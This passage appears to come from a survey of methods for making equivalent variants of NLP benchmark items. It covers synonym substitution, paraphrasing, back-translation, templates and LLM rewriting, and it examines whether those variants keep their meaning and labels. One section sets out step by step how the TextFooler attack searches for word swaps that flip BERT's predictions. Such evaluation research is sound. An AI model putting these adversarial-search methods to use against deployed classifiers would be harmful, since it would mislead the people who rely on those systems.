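Word embeddings, which give each word a vector, offer another source. A program looks for the words whose vectors are closest to the original's. But opposites such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly identical contexts, so embeddings learned from ordinary text place them close together. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. With the distance d between two words defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, their method minimises the sum of three penalties:

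- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the words apart until d reaches 1.
- For each synonym pair, d, which pulls the words together.
- For each pair of words that were close to begin with, max(0, d_new − d_old), which discourages them from drifting apart.

Before the correction, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". After it, they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correction removed the opposites, but "overpriced" also implies that the price is too high, and "afford" is a verb. The neighbours of "British" now included "London" and "BBC".

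Masked language models such as BERT predict a missing word from its context, so their suggestions tend to be fluent but may not keep the original meaning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *BERT-ATTACK* that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. They therefore leave the original word in the sentence when the model suggests replacements. The model can still suggest antonyms, so they remove these with a dictionary when the task is to classify sentiment. This filter wouldn't remove "dog", which keeps the sentiment but changes the answer to the question "Which animal do I like?"

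Chiang and Lee took words that an attack had replaced in news articles and sorted the top 30 candidate substitutes from each source by type. The table shows the average number of each type.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Another form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
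| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Nobody rated the words in the last column, and some may be acceptable substitutes that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. But a program that uses these lists still depends heavily on the filter applied afterward.

A substitute with roughly the right meaning can still be too strong or sound wrong with the words around it. "Gargantuan" and "great" can both mean very large, but a reviewer who praises "great character interaction" wouldn't call it "gargantuan". People say "daunting task" but rarely "daunting job".

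### How TextFooler searches

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard way to attack text classifiers. An attack in this sense is a program that searches for an edit that makes a model change a correct prediction. TextFooler works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It ranks the words by this effect and skips function words such as "the".
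2. For the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 neighbours from the corrected embeddings and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each candidate into the text and discards any that make the whole text too dissimilar, as measured by the cosine similarity of text embeddings.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar and stops. Otherwise it makes the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

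One film review described the characters as "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. Across a sample of film-review sentences, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On SNLI, the entailment dataset, it cut accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%.

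Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that the similarity check in step 3 compared each new text with the previous version, not with the original, so a text could change a lot and still pass every check. When they compared each version with the original at the same threshold, the share of successful attacks fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

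### What people were asked

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI items, with two native speakers completing each task. People gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI items. They also rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (½) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI items.

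Morris and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They describe four constraints that an attack may have to satisfy, depending on its purpose, and illustrate them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" from Shakespeare.

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same, so "a winter's day" fails.
- Grammaticality: the edit must not add errors, so "Shall I compares thee" fails.
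- Overlap: the text must stay close to the original in its characters, so heavy misspelling fails.
- Non-suspicion: the text must not look altered, so "Am I gonna compare thee" fails.

Researchers tested TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack. Ten crowd workers rated each of 100 altered texts per attack and dataset on whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

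Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the wording of the question. Two long sentences that differ in one word are similar even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues note that the crowdsourcing site's ready-made form, which asks how similar two sentences are, favours synonym attacks for this reason. Asking about meaning doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added an example and explained that they weren't asking whether both words fit the same context.

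The two studies also used different judges and attacked different models, so wording may not explain the whole gap. The 92% figure measures whether the label stayed the same, not the meaning. Mozes and colleagues' raters likewise found that most of the reviews TextFooler altered had kept their sentiment. TextFooler's edits may therefore be good enough for testing sentiment labels even though they are poor synonyms. They are riskier for entailment. Jin and colleagues note that replacing "kid" with "girl" can turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

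### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgement. They asked people to rate pairs of words, and then whole texts produced under different thresholds. This led them to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the texts. They also rejected any edit in which the grammar checker found a new error. The stricter attack performed very differently against BERT:

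| Dataset | Success with original settings | Success with strict settings | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Most of the original successes therefore depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude. Strict thresholds also exclude some good edits, so the lower rate doesn't show that BERT resists nearly all valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements with lower similarity scores.

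The strict attack also often changed only a word's ending because, as Chiang and Lee found, another form of the same word tends to have a higher similarity score than a true synonym. These changes are often ungrammatical, but the grammar checker misses many of them. When the researchers put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 news texts, the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. In one review, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" made BERT's prediction switch from negative to positive. The review is still negative, so this is a real failure of the model, but it isn't evidence of how the model handles synonyms.

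### Errors across several words

Most attacks replace more than one word, and the meaning stays the same only if every replacement is acceptable. If each replacement independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance that five replacements are all acceptable is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average news text of 39 words, which would lower the chance to 39%. To keep the meaning of 95% of such texts, each replacement would have to be acceptable 99.4% of the time.

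Hauser and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how many successful attacks were valid. They studied TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which also uses BERT to find substitutes. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 replacements in a short stretch of text and rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning had survived. A replacement counted as valid if its average rating was above 5, or "somewhat agree". This gives the share of valid replacements, p. If P(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

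Σᵢ P(i) pⁱ.

A TextFooler attack had a 24% chance of being valid if it changed one word, 6% if it changed two and 1% if it changed three. Averaged over attacks that changed any number of words, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid. The figure was about 1% for BAE and in between for the other two attacks. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid is based on these averages.

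The formula assumes that replacements are independent, although each one affects the next. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate therefore makes the attacks look better than they are, partly because readers are probably less likely to accept several changes when they see them together.

But good replacements may also cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate of valid attacks too low. Suppose every attack changes two words and half of all replacements are valid. The formula gives 25% valid attacks, but if the good replacements always occur together, the true share is 50%. Under the same extreme assumption, up to 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid if all of them changed the same number of words, and at least 76% would still be invalid.

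These percentages also refer to meaning, so an evaluator shouldn't quote them as a rate of wrong labels.

### How a search selects invalid edits

A search can produce mostly invalid failures even when nearly all the edits it tries are valid. Suppose that 2% of possible edits are invalid. Invalid edits change a model's prediction 80% of the time, because a good model responds to the new meaning, while valid ones do so 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 edits, 20 are invalid and 16 of those change the prediction. The other 980 produce about 10 changes. About 62% of the failures found are therefore invalid, or

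(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.62.

The problem gets worse as models improve. Invalid edits cause about 5% of the failures in a fragile model that changes its prediction on 30% of valid edits, but 94% in a model that does so on only 0.1%. This may be one reason why most of TextFooler's variants kept their labels in 2019. The same attack on a much more robust model could produce a far larger share of invalid variants, so the old figure of 92% can't be assumed to hold for new results.

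Trying many edits per item also inflates the total number of failures. Suppose an attack tries up to 50 independent edits on each item, with the first set of rates above, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. It will appear to break 73% of the items, but it would break 39% if it could avoid invalid edits. The invalid edits therefore make a real weakness in the model look almost twice as common as it is.

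A search for substitutes can also favour unusual words. In the news data that Hauser and colleagues studied, the typical word that TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in the model's training set, while the typical replacement appeared 18 times. The model may therefore fail on some items because the replacement was rare in its training data, even when a reader would accept the substitution.

### Substitution without a search

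Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler on words chosen at random instead of by importance, keeping the share of altered words the same. BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%. This version still searched for the most damaging replacement for each word, so fully random substitution would probably have reduced accuracy less.

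Evaluators still use random substitution. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) replaces a set percentage of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with WordNet synonyms, and describes the meaning as largely preserved. Tran's software library tries to avoid wrong senses by choosing synonyms that fit the context. In a test on only six texts, an LLM judge rated 74% of the library's word-level edits as preserving the meaning, but those edits included typos and other changes as well as synonyms.

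A language model can also choose the synonyms. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to replace words throughout a question while preserving its meaning and technical terms. This lowered the scores of 23 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by an average of 7.7 points, compared with only 1.6 points when Llama changed the sentence structure instead.

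The researchers report no human check of the altered questions, and one of their examples is doubtful. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The substitution changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". The correct option is still D, but the question no longer tests whether a model recognises the term.

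Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues interpret as greater fragility. Damaged questions could produce a similar pattern. If one question in six became unanswerable and models guessed among four options, a model that originally scored 86.1% would lose about 10 points, and one that scored 57.2% would lose about 5. The models with those scores lost 9.7 and 5.7 points. The fit is only rough, since Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points rather than the predicted 6.8. But without checking the questions, we can't tell how much of the loss was due to the models.

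Such a check is straightforward for random substitution, because people can estimate the validity rate from a random sample of the variants. An evaluator who uses a search has to check the variants the search kept, rather than a random sample of all the edits it tried, because the search doesn't keep edits at random. In the example above, 2% of the edits tried were invalid, compared with 62% of the failures.

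Random substitution estimates how much accuracy a model loses on average under a particular editing rule, whereas a search tests whether any acceptable substitution makes the model fail. A single valid example is enough to show that one does.

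## Paraphrase models and back-translation

Replacing single words leaves the structure of a sentence unchanged. Evaluators reword whole sentences to find out whether a model depends on that structure. This gives the rewriting program more freedom, so it can change the correct answer in more ways.

### Ways of rewording a sentence

Back-translation uses one system to translate a sentence from English into another language, such as French, and a second system to translate it back. The new English usually differs from the original because most sentences have several acceptable translations. If both systems always output the most probable translation, the result tends to stay close to the original. Choosing at random among less probable translations gives more variety but also more errors.

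Translation also supplied the training data for models that paraphrase directly. For *ParaNMT-50M* (2018), Wieting and Gimpel took a large collection of Czech sentences with English translations, machine-translated the Czech into English, and paired the results with the existing translations. This produced more than 50 million pairs of English sentences with roughly the same meaning. Developers balance variety against faithfulness by choosing which pairs to keep for training. Nearly identical pairs teach a model to copy, while very different pairs are more likely to contain mistranslations.

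Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, gave the paraphrase model a second input, the grammatical structure that the paraphrase should have. The choice of structure affects how much of the original meaning is kept, because a structure with no room for one of the original clauses is likely to make the model leave that clause out.

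Paraphrase models can also be used to find rewriting rules. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin searched machine-made paraphrases for recurring replacements, such as "what" becoming "which" before a noun. A person can then approve a rule once instead of reading every variant. A broader rule alters more sentences but has more exceptions. For example, replacing "what" with "which" works in "What colour is the car?" but not in "What time is it?"

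Today evaluators mostly ask a general language model for paraphrases, and use the prompt and filters to balance preserving the meaning against varying the wording. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instructs the model to keep the intent, constraints, numbers, entities and requirements, and not to answer the question. It also filters the output for equivalence, because the raw paraphrases sometimes drift in meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses an LLM judge to check the meaning, and also discards paraphrases that share too many words with the original to ensure variety.

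### How the meaning drifts

Here is an invented sentence with a quantifier, a negation and a technical term:

> All the probes may not have measurably changed velocity since they lost power.

Suppose the surrounding text makes it clear that the writer means that possibly none of them has. A careless round trip through French might go like this:

> Toutes les sondes n'ont pas changé de vitesse depuis qu'elles ont perdu leur alimentation.
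>
> Not all the probes changed speed after they lost power.

The result is good English, but it differs from the original in six ways.

| Kind of drift | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "All … not" → "Not all" | Some probes may well have changed |
| Modality | "may" disappears | A possibility becomes a fact |
| Tense | "have changed" → "changed" | The statement no longer clearly reaches the present |
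| Lost qualifier | "measurably" disappears | Changes too small to measure now count |
| Generalised term | "velocity" → "speed" | A probe that only turns changes its velocity but not its speed |
| Resolved ambiguity | "since" → "after" | The reader can no longer take it to mean "because" |

French makes several of these errors easy. "Vitesse" covers both speed and velocity, "ont changé" can mean "changed" or "have changed", and "toutes … ne … pas" can mean "none" or "not all". French has no equally ambiguous word for "since" here, so the translation into French has to settle on one meaning. These errors don't affect a label such as "about spacecraft", but they could easily change the answer to a physics question.

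Changing sentence structure by rule can still cause errors of scope. Alongside their synonym test, Kostić and colleagues altered sentence structure in two steps. A parser first finds the parts of the main clause and checks which of eight transformations apply. For example, a sentence can become passive if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject isn't "it" and the main verb isn't "have". Llama-3.3-70B then carries out one of the permitted changes. "Every student solved one problem" meets the conditions for the passive, but "One problem was solved by every student" suggests that they all solved the same problem, while the original allows each student a different one. The only safeguard against this is the instruction to Llama to preserve the content.

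The gap between the effects of synonyms and structure was wide on MMLU but much smaller on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a stretch of the passage. SQuAD scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, fell by an average of 2.7 points for structure and 3.4 for synonyms. The synonym prompt for SQuAD protected the answer in the passage, whereas on MMLU Llama could rewrite options such as "Hierarchy of needs". This difference fits the suspicion that damaged terms caused part of the MMLU loss, although the tasks and scores differ too.

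Counting shared words won't reveal drift in meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not. It generated the pairs by word swapping and back-translation, and people judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. Systems of the time, trained on earlier paraphrase collections, classified fewer than 40% of the pairs correctly. Adding *PAWS* examples to their training raised this to 85%.

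*Same Question, Different Answers* measures overlap as the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter text. The two flight phrases score 1, the maximum, while "How old is Ben?" and "What is Ben's age?" mean the same but score at most 0.5. Limiting overlap can therefore make paraphrases more varied, but a separate check is needed to confirm that they keep the original meaning.

### Fluent paraphrases that ask something else

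People who check paraphrases written by language models often reject a substantial share. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human annotators accepted 90.0% of 2,429 reworded task instructions for one benchmark and 84.5% of 2,615 for another. Acceptance rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the benchmark and the paraphrasing method. These were instructions rather than test questions, and the models that wrote them are now old.

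A more recent audit compared three paraphrasing models on the same questions. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) describes a program that generates fictional research projects, folders of data for them, and questions whose answers it can calculate. The questions follow stiff templates, so a language model rewrites them the way a researcher might ask them. Bentham and Srikumar compared 50 rewritten questions from each model with the templates. The table shows their judgements, followed by two models' accuracy on a larger set of 500 questions.

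| | Template | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | – | 96% | 78% | 62% |
| Unambiguous | – | 98% | 80% | 68% |
| Fluent | – | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4's accuracy | 49.2% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy | 43.7% | 41.9% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Almost all the rewrites were fluent, so fluency is very weak evidence that the meaning survived. The paraphraser's size is also a poor guide, since the largest of the three did worst. With only 50 questions, the 95% intervals for Gemma (about 48% to 74%) and Qwen3 (about 65% to 87%) overlap, so their order is uncertain, but GPT-OSS is clearly better than Gemma.

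What an evaluator would conclude about Claude Opus 4.6 also depends on the paraphraser. Natural wording seems to lower its score by 2 points when GPT-OSS writes the paraphrases and by 16 points when Gemma does.

One template selects measurements in which oscillations died out after at most 269.3 seconds. Qwen3's paraphrase selects those in which they "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which is nearly the opposite. Other paraphrases change the condition but happen to keep the same answer. Gemma changed an acidity condition from "one of 4.0, 5.0, or 6.0" to a range from 4.0 to 6.0. The answer stays the same because the only other value in the data is 7.0, but a single measurement at 4.5 could have changed it.

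GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, less than the audit would suggest. If 38% of Gemma's rewrites were wrong and each one turned a correct answer into an error, the drop would have been 18.7 points. The actual drop may be smaller partly because a question can keep its old answer even when its meaning changes, particularly if that answer is yes, no or "not possible", as it was for 28% of the questions.

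A paraphraser can also change what the question asks for. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a request into SQL, the standard database query language. They gave GPT-5 the correct query and the layout of the database, and asked it for ten questions that describe the query. One original question asks which countries singers over 20 come from, but a rewrite asks "how many" countries, so the model under test wrote a query that counts them. That was the right response to the rewrite, but Safarzadeh and colleagues list it among the model's failures.

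Another original question is about the number of active and closed "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County, but all ten rewrites are about schools in general. If the correct query includes the restriction to that type of school, a solver can't infer it from the rewrites. If the query doesn't include it, GPT-5 described the query accurately and the original question was wrong. Working from the query can also make a question easier. In one case, GPT-5 replaced the name of a type of school district with its database code, 52, which the solver can copy straight into the SQL.

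### Checks that miss faulty paraphrases

Safarzadeh and colleagues ranked each question's paraphrases by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's. On the paraphrases that differed most, models lost more than 10 to 15 points on Spider, the oldest of the four benchmarks, but little on BIRD, the newest. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models had seen the older questions in training.

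That interpretation holds only if distant paraphrases are as faithful as close ones. Annotators compared 300 paraphrases with their Spider originals, 100 each from the closest, middle and most distant ranks. They judged more than 85% equivalent and found no consistent difference between ranks. But with 100 pairs per rank, two validity rates near 85% can differ by about ten points by chance, so the check could easily miss a real difference of that size. If ten points more of the distant paraphrases were faulty, a robust model with 77% accuracy would lose up to 7.7 more points on them, which is at least half of a 10 to 15 point drop. The check also covered only Spider, so it can't show that the BIRD paraphrases were equally good.

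A much larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), had no human check. It used GPT-4o mini to write 264,761 paraphrases of 52,935 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and left the answer options unchanged. It tested 34 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, and most did worse on the paraphrases.

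Two instructions in the prompt look risky. The first is to avoid negations, which is hard to do when a question asks which option is *not* a mammal. The second is to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", but in many multiple-choice questions the options complete the sentence. If GPT-4o mini completed the ARC question that begins "The suspension system of a truck includes the", it would supply an answer.

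To validate the paraphrases, Lunardi and colleagues looked at how models responded to them. Models gave more distinct answers as more paraphrases of a question were added, and the researchers took this orderly increase as evidence that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. However, the number of distinct answers can't fall when a paraphrase is added, and five unrelated questions would also have produced an orderly increase. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase of each question, which suggests that the two were of similar quality, but both could have been poor. The researchers left manual checks to later work.

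The finding about rankings is more reliable. For each benchmark, the rank correlation between scores on the originals and on the paraphrases was above 0.9. Faulty paraphrases don't change the ranking if they lower every model's score by a similar proportion, so this result doesn't require a high validity rate, although the estimate of the accuracy drop does.

### Questions that resist rewording

Some questions are about the exact wording of a text they quote. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) collected 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. One quotes the reply "Drop the lore man" and asks what it implies. A full answer must recognise that "drop" could mean "tell me" or "leave out". A paraphrase of the reply that chose one meaning would remove this ambiguity. A program can still reword the surrounding instruction if it treats the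 quotation as a protected span.

Foster and colleagues had Qwen3 14B produce up to ten versions of each question. They obtained no acceptable version for 14 of the 236 questions and left those 14 out of the comparison between original and reworded questions. They don't say why the 14 failed. Nine were logic questions, so about 10% of the logic questions dropped out, compared with 3% of the rest. The benchmark's category for use, mention and quotation lost none of its 12 questions, even though those questions are about wording.

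Dropping them left a sample that contains less logic and is slightly harder. The 17 models averaged about 51% on the missing questions and 39.7% on the 222 that remained, so dropping questions alone lowers the benchmark average by 0.7 points. Foster and colleagues avoid counting this as an effect of rewording by using the same 222 questions on both sides of the comparison. Even so, the result applies only to questions that Qwen3 could reword. The loss can be serious for small categories such as predicate logic, which deals with words such as "all" and "some" and went from five questions to three.

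Keeping a question that is hard to reword may do more harm than dropping it. One original question asks for a "Miltonic sonnet", a form with specific rules, but its accepted rewrite asks for a sonnet "inspired by Milton". Another presents a passage by Kant with the word "genome" inserted, and a good answer should point out the anachronism. Its rewrite adds a question about Kant's theory, which draws attention away from the inserted word. Both rewrites passed the automatic checks without a warning.

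The 12 questions about use, mention and quotation may have had the same problem. Human assessors gave answers to the originals an average of 37.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, gave answers to the reworded versions 23.5%. This 14.2-point gap is the largest for any category with at least ten questions, and more than twice the overall gap of 6.2 points. Part of it may come from the change of judge, and twelve questions is a small sample. Still, a low exclusion rate doesn't prove that the questions were easy to reword, since it can also mean that the filter accepted rewordings it should have rejected.

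## New equivalent items from templates and language models

A reworded question is still recognisably the same question, and the model may have seen the original in training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models, and classed 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge's as contaminated. Developers can remove text that overlaps with test questions from their training data. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports removing 20,671 samples from the data for the later stages of training. These samples matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has done this, or how well it worked.

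Benchmark makers therefore want new items that measure the same thing, but writing them from scratch is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, at more than $120,000, or about $270 per question. It is much cheaper to derive new items from old ones by turning a question into a template or having a language model rewrite it.

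### Templates

A template replaces some of a question's words and numbers with slots. The coin question might become:

> {Name 1} has {a} coins. {Name 2} has {d} fewer coins than {Name 1}. How many coins does {Name 2} have?

The template's author lists the values that each slot may take and writes a formula for the answer, here a − d. The slots also need joint conditions, because otherwise a program could choose a = 4 and d = 12, which leaves Ben with −8 coins, or use the same name twice, which gives Anna fewer coins than herself. Setting d = 1 also produces the ungrammatical "1 fewer coins".

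Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote templates for 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each. The templates set conditions on the numbers, typically divisibility, so that the answer would be a whole number. They kept the numbers in ranges close to the original ones to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. Programs checked that the original numbers met every condition and gave the original answer, and people read ten versions per template. If fewer than two of the tested models solved a version, a person reviewed it. This last check is good at finding wrong formulas, because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake as the formula. It misses versions that are strange or too easy but still solvable.

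Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, built nine GSM8K templates with about 100,000 versions each. Some conditions on the numbers keep the story consistent. In a question about popcorn, the number of kernels that pop first is always a multiple of 16, because the story may later use a quarter of a quarter of it, which must be a whole number. The rate in the third stage is always higher than in the second, so the story's description of an increase stays true.

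Other versions go wrong even though their labels are correct:

- **Impossible values.** One version has a 1,276-foot dolphin carrying 11 remoras, each 29 feet long. The allowed values go up to a dolphin of 15,750 feet. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got the 1,276-foot version wrong in five of eight attempts, but its mistakes were in dividing 319 by 1,276.
- **Broken wording.** Another template produces "10 hectares of pineapples field", although Kim and colleagues had corrected grammatical flaws in the templates.
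- **Missing steps.** In a third template, fog takes 33 minutes to cover every 4 miles of a city, and the city is 28 miles across. The solver has to divide 28 by 4 and multiply by 33. But in one version out of twelve, the city is exactly as wide as the stated distance, so the answer is already in the question.

The same slot can matter much more to one model than to another. One template asks about sugar and water mixed in a given ratio, with 15 possible values for the water. Versions with the value 1 accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on this template, and in these the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on a juggling question involved the fraction 2/7. These failures occurred in under 1% of the versions of either template, but they show that a number intended as an incidental can act as a radical for a particular model.

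Templates can also be translated. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) made templates for 248 questions from MGSM, a multilingual version of part of GSM8K, and limited the slots to names and numbers to make translation easier. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the templates into other languages. Native speakers reviewed them, a program compared them with the English, and people corrected any that failed.

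Changing only the numbers in the English questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 96.4% to 81.5%, but Gemini 3.0 Pro's only from 98.0% to 94.4%. A model should rarely match a wrong label, and Gemini matched 94.4% of the new labels, so no more than about 5.6% of them can be wrong. Most of GPT-4.1's 14.9-point loss must therefore have another cause, such as memorisation of the original questions or harder arithmetic in the new ones.

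### Rewriting with a language model

Templates suit questions whose answers a formula can calculate. A language model can rewrite almost any question, and it can change more than the wording. Sun and colleagues describe three well-known methods as combinations of simpler steps:

| Step | Clean-Eval | ITD | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the sentence structure | yes | yes | yes |
| Substitute synonyms | yes | yes | yes |
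| Translate into Chinese and back | yes | – | – |
| Add a relevant scenario | – | yes | yes |
| Paraphrase the answer options | – | yes | yes |
| Add wrong options | – | – | yes |
| Shuffle the options | – | – | yes |

*Inference-Time Decontamination* (ITD, 2024) rewrites a question repeatedly, because some questions still look contaminated after the first attempt. Each rewrite can change the question's meaning, and the correct answer changed at some point for 3.9% of GSM8K questions. If all of those questions kept their old labels, a robust model with 90% accuracy would appear to lose 3.5 points.

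Adding wrong options carries its own risk, because a new option may actually be correct. One ARC-Challenge question asks which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans, and the answer is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. In Sun and colleagues' example of MPA, the reworded question asks how the Sun influences "the behavior and characteristics of ocean waters", and a new option is "The Sun affects the ocean's salinity levels". That option is true, since evaporation makes seawater saltier. A model could reasonably choose it, but the scoring program would mark the answer wrong.

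### Inherited and generated labels

All three methods keep the original question's label. That label is correct as long as the rewriting hasn't changed the answer, so a checker can compare the two versions without solving either.

A language model can also write a new question "of the same kind". Asked to mimic the question about the Sun, GPT-4o wrote one about the Moon's role in the tides. The old answer doesn't apply to the new question, so GPT-4o supplied a new one. A label generated this way is correct only if the model can solve its own question. Comparing the new question with the old one won't reveal a wrong label, so someone has to work out the answer. Templates also produce new labels, but these come from a formula that a person can check once.

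Sun and colleagues give an example of a wrong generated label. The original question, from MMLU, describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. The generated question asks for the philosophical definition of "morally wrong" in contemporary ethics. GPT-4o chose the option about violating a universal law, while a human expert chose the one about principles of fairness and justice. The expert's answer is also open to dispute, because the generator replaced a question that had a fairly settled answer with one that philosophers disagree about.

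### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues tested whether rewritten benchmarks work. They argue that a good rewrite should meet two conditions. A model that has never seen the benchmark should get the same questions right before and after rewriting, and training on the original questions should not change which rewritten questions a model gets right.

Score each question 1 if a model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let u be the list of scores that a clean model, which has not seen the benchmark, gets on the original questions. Let v be its list on the variants, and w the list that the same model gets on the variants after training on the originals. The normalised Hamming distance H between two lists is the share of positions at which they differ. The two measures are then

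Fidelity = 1 − H(u, v),

Resistance = 1 − H(v, w).

The second is short for contamination resistance. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses that term differently, to describe test data that a model can answer but can't learn from.

Here is an invented example with five items:

| Item | Clean model, original | Clean model, variant | Contaminated model, variant |
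|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The clean model gets three out of five items right on both versions, so its accuracy is the same even though its results differ on items 3 and 4. Those two differences give a fidelity of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On the variants, contamination changes only the result for item 3, so resistance is 0.8.

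Sun and colleagues needed models that had not seen the benchmarks, so they ran three contamination tests on 14 models and kept the ten that passed all of them. These models had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The study used five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places. GPT-4o rewrote the questions using 20 strategies, of which 16 were meant to preserve the meaning and four generated new questions. The researchers then contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild version, they trained it on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples. In the intensive version, they trained it on the benchmark alone for three passes.

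These are some of the average scores on MMLU:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Back-translation | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Shuffled options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
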